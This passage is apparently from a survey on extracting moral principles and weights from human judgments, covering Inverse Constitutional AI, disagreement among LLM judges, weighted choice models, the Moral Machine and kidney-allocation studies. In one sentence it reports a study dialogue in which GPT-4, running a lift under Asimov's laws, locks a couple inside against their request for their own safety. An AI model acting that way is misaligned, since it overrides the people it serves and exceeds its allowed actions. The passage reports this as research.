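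Sorensen and colleagues tested whether the decoder responded to the meaning of the profiles, since it could in principle have learned to use them in a way that had little to do with their content. They picked pairs of profiles that led to very different predictions about the same item, and asked Gemini to match each prediction to its profile. Gemini was right between 80 and 96 percent of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For the item "Choosing not to get a vaccine", the decoder gave "moral" a probability of 92 percent with a profile stressing individual liberty, and "immoral" 94 percent with one that put the collective good first. The decoder was therefore responding to the meaning of the profiles, at least where they made a large difference to its predictions.

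### Predicting moral verdicts

Profiles did best on ValuePrism, which contains moral judgments, but the dataset is less relevant than this suggests because its "raters" are values, rights and duties rather than people. Sorensen and colleagues treated each one as a separate rater and used the verdicts that go with it as its "ratings". Each rater represents a single concern, whereas the woman in the trolley example has many concerns, which can conflict.

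This makes ValuePrism another test with planted principles. Because the text of each value is known, Sorensen and colleagues could give it directly to the decoder, which then correctly predicted 80.1 percent of the held-out judgments. The decoder reached 77.3 percent with a profile inferred from other judgments, and 59.2 percent with no information. The inferred profile captured about 80 percent of the predictive information that the true text provided. It's encouraging that a model could infer a description from judgments that was almost as useful as the original. The decoder also predicted better with the true text than with 32 example judgments, so a correct principle can be more useful to a model than a long list of cases.

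Even with the true text, the decoder got one judgment in five wrong, either because it misapplied some of the values or because some of the recorded judgments did not follow from them. In a test on a real person, a wrong prediction could have either of these causes or could result from a wrong principle, and the score alone would not be enough to tell which.

ValuePrism cannot show how well profiles predict individuals' moral verdicts. The hate-speech data are more relevant because the raters were people making contested evaluative judgments. A profile raised accuracy there by about four points, and a similar gain may be more realistic for people's moral verdicts than the 18 points in ValuePrism. However, judging whether a comment is hateful is still quite different from deciding who should live.

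Keswani and colleagues predicted individuals' moral choices using simple statistical models with numerical weights on the patients' features. The error rate was 5 to 16 percent higher for participants whose answers and fitted models were unstable than for stable participants, and the unstable group's errors increased over time. A constitution extracted from an unstable participant's answers would probably have the same problem, because it comes from the answers and not the form of the model. An average score across people can hide this by combining some who are nearly perfectly predictable with others whom no method could predict well.

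Results on chatbot preferences carry over to moral verdicts only in part. The failure to improve predictions of ordinary AlpacaEval choices is weak evidence about moral cases, because the judge model had probably learned from very similar preferences already and had little left to gain. When people disagree about a moral question, a model's default answer can match only one side, so information about the individual can help more. In the controversial kidney comparisons, for example, there was a gap of 24 points between the popular answer and the participants' own stability. But moral cases also require more of a principle. The woman's principles have to settle cases in which saving more lives means using someone, while a preference for numbered lists can improve predictions without being weighed against anything.

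The consistency figures don't apply to chatbot replies either. The 87 percent limit for hard choices between kidney patients doesn't show how often an annotator would change her mind about two replies. Researchers would have to repeat some comparisons to learn whether a score of 70 percent is close to the limit or far below it.

A good test on moral verdicts would use cases people disagree about and repeat some of those cases a week later. It would compare predictions based on "no using" with the model's unaided answers and with the woman's own earlier verdicts. It would also need many participants, because with 60 held-out dilemmas and an accuracy of around 80 percent, one person's score has a standard error of about five points, which is larger than the gain from value profiles in the hate-speech data. Averaging over a hundred people would reduce the standard error to about half a point.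 That average could show whether extracted principles help predict people's verdicts in general, but not whether this woman's principle helps predict hers.

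## What happens when a different model applies the same principles

A principle's predictions can change when a different model applies it, even if it is written in plain English. In the narrow bridge case, the agent pushes a man aside to reach the switch. One model may classify this as only moving him out of the way, so "no using" doesn't apply. Another may classify treating a man as an obstacle as a way of using him, so the two models would predict different answers from the same principle.

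Clifford and colleagues divide extraction into three jobs to study this problem. As in Inverse Constitutional AI, a discoverer proposes principles and an annotator assigns each principle a vote on each pair of options. An executor then uses the votes, or the text of the principles, to reach a single verdict. In Inverse Constitutional AI, a language model does this last job with the constitution in its instructions.

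### Why a list of principles is not a decision rule

Suppose a man asks a friend whether his first novel is any good. She can tell him that the plot doesn't work, or she can praise the book. A constitution contains "be honest" and "be kind", and the annotator votes for the criticism under one principle and for the praise under the other. A majority vote is tied, and Clifford and colleagues break ties by taking whichever option comes first. A priority vote follows whichever principle has the better record on earlier choices. A language model might choose honesty because the man is about to send the book to publishers. All of these verdicts are consistent with the constitution, because it doesn't specify how to weigh honesty against kindness.

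Clifford and colleagues tested five executors on AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. From each dataset, they used 520 or 800 pairs of replies for extraction and 128 or 400 for testing. They ran the whole procedure with each of six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1), for 18 combinations of model and dataset. They built each 30-principle constitution one principle at a time, always adding the one that most improved a majority vote on the training choices.

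The table gives the average percentage of test choices that each executor predicted correctly. The margins of error are two or three points.

| Executor | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Majority vote | 60.7 | 64.6 |
| Priority vote | 60.1 | 62.5 |
| Many small decision trees combined | 61.3 | 64.6 |
| One decision tree | 58.0 | 62.3 |

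With the original principles, the judge and the majority vote gave the same verdict on only 73.4 percent of pairs. When they disagreed, exactly one of them was right. This was the judge on about 15 percent of all pairs and the majority vote on about 11 percent. The judge was therefore right in 57 percent of their disagreements, which isn't much better than chance.

Clifford and colleagues think the judge does better because it can decide which principles matter, add criteria the list omits and fall back on its own preferences. If they are right, some of its accuracy comes from the judge rather than the constitution. We can't tell how much from their comparison, because it doesn't include a judge without a constitution. On ordinary AlpacaEval choices, Findeis and colleagues found that GPT-4o did slightly better without a constitution.

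Part of the majority vote's problem was the choice of principles. The vote scored 69.5 percent on the training pairs, almost nine points higher than on the test pairs. In the constitution that DeepSeek produced for AlpacaEval, the typical (median) principle applied to about two of the 520 training pairs and was right both times. On the test pairs, the typical principle never applied. When Clifford and colleagues instead chose principles by right votes minus wrong votes, the majority vote's test score rose by about a point.

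A judge may also apply a principle differently when it sees the whole list. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, asked six models whether 500 conversations broke any of 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published guidelines for its models. Depending on the judge, verdicts on 65 to 79 percent of the rules shifted significantly when it saw all the rules instead of just one, and almost all of these shifts were towards leniency. In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent to try giving a 10-year-old melatonin for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule about regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violation when it saw all 57.

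The judges' overall verdicts almost always followed from the rule-by-rule verdicts they gave in the same response, so the inconsistency came from how they read the individual rules. Clifford and colleagues' judge may likewise have disagreed with the majority vote partly over what single principles mean, as well as how to weigh them. Explicit priorities seem to help. Liao and colleagues had a model revise the rules to make them less ambiguous, and the two best versions both added a hierarchy and exemptions. Each made roughly a fifth of the conversations newly consistent and 4 percent newly inconsistent.

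A decision tree also states its priorities explicitly, but a small tree can't count votes. Suppose that d principles, where d is odd, each favour A or B. A branch can safely end in "A" only after it has found (d + 1)/2 votes for A, because otherwise all the votes it hasn't checked could be for B. This leaves at most (d − 1)/2 votes unchecked, so the branch covers at most 2^((d − 1)/2) combinations of votes. A has the majority in 2^(d − 1) combinations, and the tree therefore needs at least

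2^(d − 1) / 2^((d − 1)/2) = 2^((d − 1)/2)

branches that end in "A". For 29 principles this is 16,384, while a tree for a priority vote needs only 59 branches in all. Small trees consequently tend to learn something like a priority rule. That would suit the man who always puts his promises first, but not someone who weighs many minor considerations against each other.

### Refining the principles

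Many of the original principles, such as a preference for replies with more specific hashtags, were too narrow to be useful. Clifford and colleagues' refinement procedure, ICAI+, drops such candidates early and rewrites mediocre ones. It tests each candidate on up to 100 training comparisons in sequence. In most set-ups, it drops a candidate that applies to fewer than 2 percent of comparisons after the first 50, or whose accuracy is below 55 percent once it has more than four votes.

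If a candidate principle's accuracy is between 55 and 65 percent, the discoverer receives some comparisons that the principle got wrong and some that it got right. It then rewrites the principle to correct the mistakes while keeping the right answers, and adds the new version to the pool of candidates. The rewrites often add an exception. For instance, one favours concrete details "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format".

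The early filter is rather strict. ICAI+ discards a principle that gets at most two of its first five votes right, and a principle that is right 65 percent of the time in the long run has almost a one in four chance of doing that. But the surviving principles were much broader. Averaged over the 18 combinations, a principle in the final constitution applied to about 17 percent of test pairs before refinement and 50 percent after. Accuracy rose from about 60 to 62 percent.

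Refining the principles improved the majority vote by almost four points, to 64.6 percent, but the judge by only one, to 65.5 percent. Agreement between the two rose from 73.4 to 78.4 percent. The main improvement seems to be that the refined principles generalized better to new data. Their average accuracy fell by less than four points between the training and test pairs, compared with 12 points for the original principles. Rewriting contributed to this, since majority votes of ten rewritten principles were more accurate than those of ten that had passed the filter unchanged.

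With refined principles, an auditor could use a vote count that she can check by hand and lose little or no accuracy. However, the refined principles applied to three times as many cases, and the judge improved by only a point. The coverage and accuracy of individual principles are therefore weak evidence of how well a whole constitution will predict choices, since several broad principles may repeat each other.

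### Changing the annotator

Clifford and colleagues next took ten original and ten refined principles from each discoverer and had all six models annotate them. For the original principles, two models agreed 82.8 percent of the time on whether a principle applied. When both thought it did, they voted for the same reply 72.2 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. For the refined principles, the figures were 80.9 and 73.0 percent. (The paper's list of contributions gives 73.0 percent for the original principles, but its detailed tables assign that figure to the refined ones.)

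When a single model annotated the same principles twice with its randomness setting at zero, its votes matched only 80.5 percent of the time. A model would match itself at that rate if it had a stable reading of each principle but departed from it at random in about 11 percent of votes. Two models with identical readings and the same rate of random departures would also agree 80.5 percent of the time. The two models agreed on 72.2 percent of votes, which implies that their stable readings differ in about 14 percent of votes. On this rough calculation, more than two-thirds of the disagreement between the models would have occurred even if their readings had been identical.

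The models also differed in ability. Pairs that included GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest of the six, agreed on about 66 percent of votes, and the other pairs on about 75 percent. The instructions may have lowered agreement further. They required annotators to be decisive and to abstain only if a principle could not apply to either text, so a model judging politeness had to pick one of two replies even when both were equally polite. An unsure model had to pick the one that "fits better overall", which could let its general preferences affect the vote.

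Refinement raised agreement on votes by less than a point, well within the margin of error. One likely reason is that ICAI+ rewrites a principle to make one annotator's votes match people's choices, without checking how another model applies it. The added exceptions may also create new disagreements, because a second model has to decide whether an exception holds as well as which reply fits the main clause. Agreement about whether principles applied fell, largely because of GPT-5.4-nano.

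Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, found some evidence that models agree less when a criterion includes exceptions. Six inexpensive models judged support conversations against criteria that were each phrased several ways. The odds that two models disagreed were 5.6 times as high for criteria with negations, conditions or exceptions as for plain ones. The effect of exceptions depended on the cases. With English criteria and ordinary conversations, adding an exception barely lowered agreement, from 0.77 to 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On cases written to test the boundaries of each criterion, agreement fell from 0.89 to 0.73. A language model wrote all the criteria and test cases, and the study measured only consistency, so it doesn't establish which verdicts were correct.

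### Changing the discoverer

Different models can also find different principles in the same choices. Using PRISM, Clifford and colleagues compared constitutions from DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini that predicted test choices almost equally well (65.7 and 66.0 percent). The principles from DeepSeek favoured replies that showed understanding of the user's concern or fully played a character. Those from GPT-4o-mini favoured replies that invited the user to say more, described cleaning steps in more detail or gave practical advice about cash flow.

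This is an example of underdetermination, but we may learn little from it about the two models. Inverse Constitutional AI selects its candidates partly at random, so two runs with the same discoverer could also produce very different lists. Without comparing such runs, we can't tell how much of the difference came from changing the model.

Findeis and colleagues had GPT-4o extract constitutions from reversed AlpacaEval choices, then gave the one with the best training score to Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku. Both Claude models used it effectively on the test choices, though less well than GPT-4o. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than guessing with GPT-4o's constitutions for the reversed data, so a constitution can also fail to transfer because the new model has limited ability to follow instructions that go against its preferences.

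The success with Claude is encouraging but easy to overrate, because Findeis and colleagues ran only four repetitions, all with the same constitution. The reversed choices are also a lenient test, because a model can do well on them by picking the worse reply, even if it interprets the principles differently from GPT-4o.

### Rules with more than one reasonable reading

Lawyers have long known that people can accept the same rule and disagree about what it requires. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI constitutions have the same problem. "Minimise harm", for instance, may cover only physical injury, or it may also cover emotional and reputational damage. In one dialogue from the paper, GPT-4 operated a lift under Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let people come to harm. When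 a couple asked to go down to the lobby during a deadly outbreak, GPT-4 decided to lock them in the lift for their own safety.

He et al. had five openly available models judge whether chatbot replies complied with 56 rules adapted from an earlier Claude constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. Unanimity is a demanding test, since five judges who each independently departed from a shared reading 13 percent of the time would disagree in about half of all cases. But for a rule that replies should "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the models disagreed in over 85 percent of conversations. For that to happen by chance, each model would have to depart from a shared reading about a third of the time. It's more likely that the models had no shared reading of the rule, which is hard to apply to replies such as a soup recipe.

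Most models tended to read the rules broadly, though less so for some rules. A model that does this might well apply "no using" to the man on the narrow bridge. Telling all the judges to interpret the rules in the same way, such as by keeping closely to the text, generally reduced disagreement on the five most contested rules, but some approaches worked much better than others.

Rewriting the rules also helped. Unlike ICAI+, He and colleagues' procedure rewarded new wordings for producing agreement, here among twelve approaches to interpretation that a single model followed in turn. Average disagreement fell nearly to zero on all five of the rules they rewrote, and most of the seven people who checked the chosen revisions saw no substantial change in meaning. But some of the gain may come from making the rules easier to satisfy. One original rule required a reply to discourage and oppose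 torture, while the revision requires only that it not promote or condone torture. A reply on an unrelated subject, such as a soup recipe, clearly complies with the revision but arguably breaks the original rule.

Written criteria leave more room for interpretation on some questions than on others. In *Lumen-bench* (2026), judge models from three companies sorted 607 chatbot responses into four classes using the same written criteria, and all three agreed on 91 percent of them. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that, for replies about violence, judges agreed most on whether the reply was a refusal, while their agreement on cultural sensitivity was close to chance. Moral principles often contain words like "use", "degrade" and "fair", which are probably closer to "culturally sensitive" than to "refused" in how much room they leave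 for interpretation.

### Would people agree any better?

The wording of extracted principles clearly has some effect, since GPT-4o predicted the reversed AlpacaEval choices better than it could have from its own preferences. But the model may still supply most of the principles' meaning. This would fit with the success of two dissimilar constitutions on PRISM and with the judge's freedom to fall back on its own preferences.

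It may also be that all general language has to be interpreted, and people would differ too. Legal systems have precedents, appeals and rules about which law takes priority partly because trained judges read the same statute in different ways. If so, 72 percent agreement might be normal for short principles and close comparisons. This seems the more plausible explanation for broad moral principles, but the legal comparison doesn't show how often people would disagree on this task. Neither Clifford and colleagues nor He and colleagues measured how often two people would apply a principle the same way.

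Researchers could test this by giving people the same principles and pairs of replies, with the same three possible votes. Some participants should repeat the task a week later, so that researchers can separate each person's inconsistency from disagreement about what the principles mean. The test should also include principles that people wrote, for example from a professional code of conduct. If people agreed about as often as models do on both kinds of principle, the problem would be that principles are written in general language. If they agreed well on the human-written principles but poorly on the extracted ones, the problem would be the extracted text. People might also agree on both far more often than models do, which would mean that the principles are clear enough but the models interpret them poorly.

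Another group of annotators should choose the better reply in each pair without seeing any principle, because two annotators can agree when they share the same tastes, regardless of the principle. If removing a principle hardly changes the votes, its wording has little effect, even when agreement is high.

When a principle is about one person, that person's reading of it matters most. For each of twenty new dilemmas, the woman could say which answer "no using" implies and, separately, what she thinks is right. If the model applies the principle differently from her, a wrong prediction may mean only that the model misread it, and she could still accept the principle as she understands it.

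## Inferring weights on moral considerations from dilemma choices

A constitution that requires a model to save lives and not to use people as means doesn't specify which principle takes priority when they conflict, as in the footbridge case, so whoever applies it has to decide. A structured model represents the priority explicitly by giving each consideration a numerical weight. Psychologists and computer scientists were fitting such models to people's moral choices before language models could write principles.

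### The weighted choice model

The model gives each option a value, which is a weighted sum of its morally relevant features:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Each x measures one feature of the option, such as the number of lives it saves, and each w is the weight on that feature. The chance that a person chooses option A over option B depends on the difference between their values:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

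Movva and colleagues used the same logistic function for chatbot replies, with features produced by an algorithm, whereas here a researcher names the considerations before fitting the model.

Suppose a woman assigns a weight of 0.4 to each life saved and a penalty of 2.0 to using a person as a means. Pulling the switch saves five people and kills one, a net gain of four lives, so its value is 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 higher than doing nothing. The model predicts an 83 percent probability that she will pull it. Pushing the man off the footbridge has the same net gain but incurs the penalty, so its value relative to doing nothing is 1.6 − 2.0 = −0.4, and the predicted probability that she will push him is 40 percent.

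| Net lives saved | Chance of acting, nobody used | Chance of acting, someone used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 17% |
| 4 | 83% | 40% |
| 5 | 88% | 50% |
| 10 | 98% | 88% |

A computer estimates the weights by finding the values that make her actual choices most probable. The ratio of the two weights is the easiest result to interpret. Since 2.0 / 0.4 = 5, she is equally likely to accept or refuse using someone when doing so saves a net five lives. The rule "No using" doesn't specify such a tradeoff. The model can't represent an absolute prohibition, because enough lives outweigh any finite penalty. If she refuses to use anyone in every dilemma, her answers set a lower limit on the penalty but no upper limit.

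### The Moral Machine and the value of pooling

The best-known data for such models come from the Moral Machine, a website that Edmond Awad and colleagues described in 2018. Visitors decide whether a self-driving car with failed brakes should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The groups are drawn from twenty kinds of character, including a girl, a female doctor, a criminal and a dog, and some pedestrians are crossing against the signal. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) reports roughly forty million decisions from over two hundred countries.

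A visitor typically judges only 13 scenarios per session. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) reduced the number of weights by translating the characters and their circumstances into 18 abstract features, such as "female", "old" and "doctor". A choice about an old woman is then also evidence about old men.

Eighteen weights are still too many to estimate reliably from one visitor's answers. Kim and colleagues fitted their model to each person's first eight answers and tested it on the other five. If the eight dilemmas differ enough (are linearly independent), then for any eight answers, even random ones, some set of weights fits them perfectly.

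Their solution was a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates the weights of individuals and their group together, much as Movva and colleagues did for annotators. It learns from the data how much individuals vary around the group's average. When someone has given few answers, the model relies mostly on the group. For a single weight, if the errors are roughly normal, the combined estimate is

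(g/t² + m/s²) / (1/t² + 1/s²),

where g is the group's average, t is the spread of individual weights around it, m is the estimate from this person's answers alone, and s is the standard error of that estimate.

Suppose a group's average weight on saving the young over the old is 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. One man's eight answers give an estimated weight of −0.5, which favours the old, with a standard error of 1.0. The combined estimate is (4 × 1.0 + 1 × −0.5) / 5 = 0.7, so the model still predicts that he will usually save the young. If he answered eighty questions with the same tendency, the standard error would fall to about 0.32 and the combined estimate to about −0.07.

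The model also learns how weights are correlated across people. For example, people who give a high weight to infants may also give a high weight to pregnant women, so a choice about one is evidence about the other. In Kim and colleagues' test, which used visitors sampled from a pool of ten thousand, predictions kept improving as the group grew from 4 people to 128. A model that treated each person separately did not improve, because it could not learn from other people's answers.

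Pooling helps most with typical people. The man in the example may favour the old, but after eight answers his estimated preference still points in the same direction as most people's, only slightly weaker. This estimate is reasonable for predicting his next choice but a poor basis for telling him what he values.

### Weights for allocating kidneys

In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. An algorithm searches for the set of swaps that gives the most patients a kidney, and several sets often tie. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) estimated weights from people's judgments and used them to break those ties.

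They began by asking 100 people which patient features a policy morally ought and ought not to consider. Eighty people named age as a feature to consider, though the instructions had used it as an example. Fifty-three named behaviour that affects health, such as drinking, and 44 named general health. Another 289 people then chose between patients described by three features. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, used to have one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and either had skin cancer in remission or had no other major health problem. These features produce eight kinds of patient and 28 pairs, and each person judged every pair.

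Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, in which patient i has a score pᵢ and the chance of choosing i over j is pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). This is the weighted choice model with p = e^V. They estimated a separate score for each kind of patient, without assuming that the effects of the three features add up in V, so the scores can be used to test that assumption. If the effects did add up, cancer would divide a patient's score by the same number in every row of this table.

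| Patient | Score if healthy | Score with cancer | Healthy score ÷ cancer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, drank rarely | 1.000 | 0.236 | 4.2 |
| 30, drank heavily | 0.103 | 0.036 | 2.9 |
| 70, drank rarely | 0.070 | 0.024 | 2.9 |
| 70, drank heavily | 0.011 | 0.003 | 4.1 |

The ratios are roughly similar, and some of the variation may be due to chance. A weighted sum would therefore describe the group's choices fairly well, at least for these three features.

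In simulations, the algorithm matched about 62 percent of patients whether or not it used the scores to break ties. But when it used them, it matched patients with the highest score nearly twice as often as those with the lowest. The order of the scores mattered far more than their size. When Freedman and colleagues replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers between 1 and 0.993, in the same order, the algorithm matched almost the same kinds of patients.

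### What the size of a weight means

A young, healthy patient who rarely drank has a score more than four times that of a similar patient with cancer. Freedman and colleagues warn that this does not make saving the first patient four times as important. The scores measure how reliably people choose one patient over the other, and people can choose very reliably even when the moral difference is small.

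The same problem affects comparisons between people. Suppose a second woman has weights of 0.8 for each life and −4.0 for using someone, twice those of the first. Both women break even at five lives, but the second pulls the switch 96 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for the first, and pushes the man 31 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent. She may care more about everything, or she may answer more consistently. We can't tell which from their choices, so only the ratios between weights are safe to compare.

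Group data add another ambiguity. A 40 percent chance of pushing may mean that each person's answer varies, or that 40 percent of people would always push and the rest never would. Asking people the same question again can separate these possibilities, and Boerstler and colleagues' repeated kidney questions showed that individuals do change their answers on close calls. Response times also suggest this. In Kim and colleagues' analysis of 1,727 American visitors to the Moral Machine, people took longer over scenarios where the model's prediction was close to 50 percent.

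Weights also depend on the researcher's list of considerations. If the list includes using people but not personal force, and the two occur together in the dilemmas, the penalty for using people will include any aversion to pushing them. Freedman and colleagues reduced this risk by asking people what mattered, but they kept only the three most popular answers. Only nine people suggested considering a patient's criminal record, though Freedman and colleagues think many more might have agreed if asked directly.

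Choosing which features to list is also a moral decision. Most people in the kidney survey did not regard race as an acceptable basis for priority, so the later choices did not include it. The Moral Machine's designers deliberately varied sex, body shape and social status. A model can estimate a weight on social status from the resulting choices, but many of the people who made them might be ashamed of that weight.

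### When considerations interact

A weighted sum assumes that each consideration contributes the same amount whatever else is true. *A Dilemma for Reasons Additivity* explains that this view is appealing partly because it matches the experience of feeling reasons pull in different directions, and because it supports the common method in moral philosophy of comparing two cases that differ in only one respect.

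James Rachels used this method to compare killing with letting die. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same, but his cousin slips, hits his head and drowns while Jones watches. Smith's behaviour seems no worse than Jones's, so Rachels concluded that killing is no worse in itself than letting die.

Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected to this type of argument. The argument assumes that a factor that matters at all must make a difference in every pair of cases where only that factor varies, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains. This would be true if an act's moral status were the sum of separate contributions. But the difference between killing and letting die might matter in some circumstances and perhaps not when both men want the boy dead. *The Significance of Value Additivity*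 gives more familiar examples of wholes that differ from the sum of their parts, such as tasty ingredients that make a disgusting dish.

Kagan's objection also applies to statistical models. Greene and colleagues' main experiment suggested that personal force matters only when the harm is intentional. Suppose the true penalty is 2.0 when force and intention are both present and zero otherwise. If the four combinations are equally common, the weighted sum that best fits these penalties by least squares has a baseline of −0.5 and adds 1.0 for force and 1.0 for intention. It gives a penalty of 0.5 to a man who accidentally knocks someone off a bridge, when the true penalty is zero, and only 1.5 to one who deliberately pushes him. Every prediction is off by 0.5, and the two weights wrongly imply that each feature matters on its own.

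Adding a term for the combination fixes this case. But with five features, allowing for every combination would take 32 weights, one for each kind of case. The model would then fit any set of verdicts without predicting new ones.

Researchers therefore need a way to find the interactions that matter. Agrawal and colleagues did this with about 15 million Moral Machine choices between groups of pedestrians. Their basic model added up the values of the characters, with penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally, and predicted 75.6 percent of held-out choices. A neural network with over three thousand parameters predicted 76.8 percent, so it must have found some patterns that the basic model missed.

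They looked for these patterns in the dilemmas where the simple model and the neural network disagreed most. Comparing the simple model with the raw choices would have been less useful, because with millions of different dilemmas the largest errors are often flukes. In one dilemma, 99 percent of 649 participants apparently chose to kill four people rather than a dog and three cats. In 44 very similar dilemmas, between 11 and 26 percent made that choice. The neural network predicted 17 percent for the first dilemma, which is much more believable.

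One group of disagreements involved a person crossing illegally in front of the car and an animal crossing legally on the other side. The simple model added the penalties for swerving and illegal crossing, and their sum outweighed the difference in value between the person and the animal. In one such dilemma it predicted that 70 percent of participants would let the car hit the person, but only 30 percent did. Agrawal and colleagues added a principle that humans come before animals, then had to make an exception for criminals, whom participants seemed to exclude from this protection. After four rounds of such changes, the interpretable model also scored 76.8 percent.

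Searching through errors like this can produce explanations that fit only one dataset, so the researchers tested three of the patterns in new experiments with predictions registered in advance. One prediction was that participants would save criminals over dogs less often than they saved other people over dogs, and this held in all 18 comparisons. Another was that children crossing illegally would receive less blame when no adult was with them. Three of the four expected differences appeared.

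All these additions raised overall accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points, so an auditor might reasonably decide that they were not worth the trouble. But the original model was wrong by 40 points in the dilemma with the animal, and its weights would have misled someone who wanted to know how people think about humans and animals.

### Rules instead of sums

People may not choose by adding up weighted considerations. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the model that best fits someone's choices may not describe how they made them. The simulated judge in their kidney study, for example, gives the kidney to the patient with more dependents. It breaks ties by choosing the patient who drank less, then the one with less criminal history, then the one who would gain more years of life.

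A weighted sum that records only which patient is ahead on each feature can reproduce this judge's choices exactly. Weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 are enough, because each is larger than all the later ones combined. We therefore can't tell from his choices alone whether he weighs all four features or decides by the first one on which the patients differ. The two accounts would be easier to distinguish if the weighted sum used the size of each difference. A patient with one more dependent but thirty fewer years to gain would then usually lose under the weighted sum but always win under the ordered rule.

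*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a model that allows for both possibilities. The model first applies an "editing rule" to each feature, which may ignore the feature, leave it unchanged or simplify it. An editing rule can also depend on other features, which allows interactions. The model then combines the edited features, either by weighting them or by a simpler method, such as counting how many favour each patient. The weighted choice model is a special case in which every feature keeps its original value.

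The editing rules came partly from interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), in which some people cared only whether a patient had any dependents, so three counted the same as one. An ordinary weighted sum would add priority for each additional dependent. Cousins and colleagues report that their models predicted kidney choices at least as well as earlier ones. Equal accuracy would not prove that people follow the rules, but people could check the rules more easily than they could check weights.

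### Considerations from a language model

Agrawal and colleagues had to read through the errors and name each pattern themselves. Language models can now suggest the considerations. In COMETH, the system presented in *Morality is Contextual* (Morlat, Nahon and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the features and an algorithm learns their weights from human judgments.

The data are 300 short scenarios, 50 for each of six actions, including euthanasia, theft and lying out of self-interest. Each of 101 participants judged 50 of the scenarios, answering "blame", "neutral" or "support", so about 17 people judged each one. For each action, COMETH groups scenarios that received similar proportions of the three answers. A language model lists five short features typical of each group, such as "late at night". Its instructions forbid moral terms such as "unfair". The model then marks which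 features each scenario has, and an algorithm learns how strongly each feature indicates that a scenario belongs to a given group. The prediction for a scenario is the majority answer in its predicted group.

Morlat and colleagues say that COMETH roughly doubled language models' agreement with the majority of participants, from about 30 to about 60 percent. The improvement was smaller and less even in their detailed results for Qwen3-Next-80B, the largest of the three models they tested. The table's figures are percentages, and its ranges cover different prompts. The last column shows COMETH's results with features the researchers wrote themselves.

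| Action | Qwen alone | Qwen with COMETH | COMETH with handwritten features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia | 10–24 | 62–76 | 90 |
| Killing to protect | 54 | 90–92 | 44 |
| Theft | 30–36 | 76–82 | 74 |
| Illegal protest | 58–68 | 52–56 | 94 |
| Lying to support someone | 56–60 | 30–40 | 32 |
| Lying out of self-interest | 42–46 | 26–36 | 20 |
| Average | 44–46 | 57–63 | 59 |

COMETH improved predictions a great deal for euthanasia, killing and theft, but made them worse for protest and both kinds of lie. The comparison also favours COMETH, because Qwen on its own was given no human judgments. A fairer comparison would have given Qwen some of the other scenarios with the participants' answers.

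The features for theft include "urgent need", which could plausibly matter morally, but also "fruit from stall", "toys from peers" and "firewood from neighbor". With 25 features for 50 scenarios, some seem to identify a particular story, like the principle about hot sauce. Morlat and colleagues describe holding scenarios back when they fit the weights, but not when the language model writes the features. If the model had already seen the test scenarios sorted by how people judged them, the scores are probably too high.

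The features can also be marked incorrectly. Morlat and colleagues print an example in which a farmer shoots a stranger walking towards his barn late at night. The features marked for this scenario include "armed attacker", although nothing in it suggests that the stranger has a weapon. An algorithm will apply the weight on that feature consistently, but its prediction still depends on how a language model interpreted the scenario.

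Accuracy depended heavily on which features were listed. The handwritten features raised it to 90 percent or more for euthanasia and protest, but reached only 44 percent for killing to protect, where the language model's features did twice as well. Neither the researchers nor the language model reliably identified the considerations that mattered, so it would be sensible to collect suggestions from both and test them on new scenarios.

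### Checking whether the choices support a ranking

Before estimating weights, researchers should check whether a person's choices are transitive, meaning that they contain no cycles and so fit some ranking. If she thinks betrayal is worse than disrespect, disrespect worse than unfairness, and unfairness worse than betrayal, her choices form a cycle that no set of weights can reproduce.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, applied this test to five language models. They asked each model which of two wrongs was worse, describing each wrong in one sentence. The wrongs violated seven principles, including fairness, loyalty and physical care, which make 21 pairs. With six levels of severity and two orders of presentation, each model produced 12 sets of 21 choices, for a total of 60 sets across the five models. Wasson and colleagues read the probability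 of each answer directly from the model. To estimate it for a person, they would have had to repeat every question many times.

A set passed the basic test if some ranking of the seven principles agreed with the more probable answer in every pair. Thirty-six of the 60 sets passed. This is much better than chance, since coin tosses on 21 pairs would produce a consistent ranking only about once in 416 attempts. With three principles, they would do so three times out of four, so a test with few principles shows little. Only 8 sets passed when each answer also needed a probability of at least 90 percent. Another test allowed a model to switch between several rankings, and 13 sets passed it.

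Wasson and colleagues also found that reversing the order of the two situations in each pair changed the ranking or the pattern of inconsistencies in 26 of 30 comparisons. One of Grok's rankings almost completely reversed. A model that often picked whichever situation came first could produce an orderly ranking, and then its reverse when the order was switched, without either having much to do with morality.

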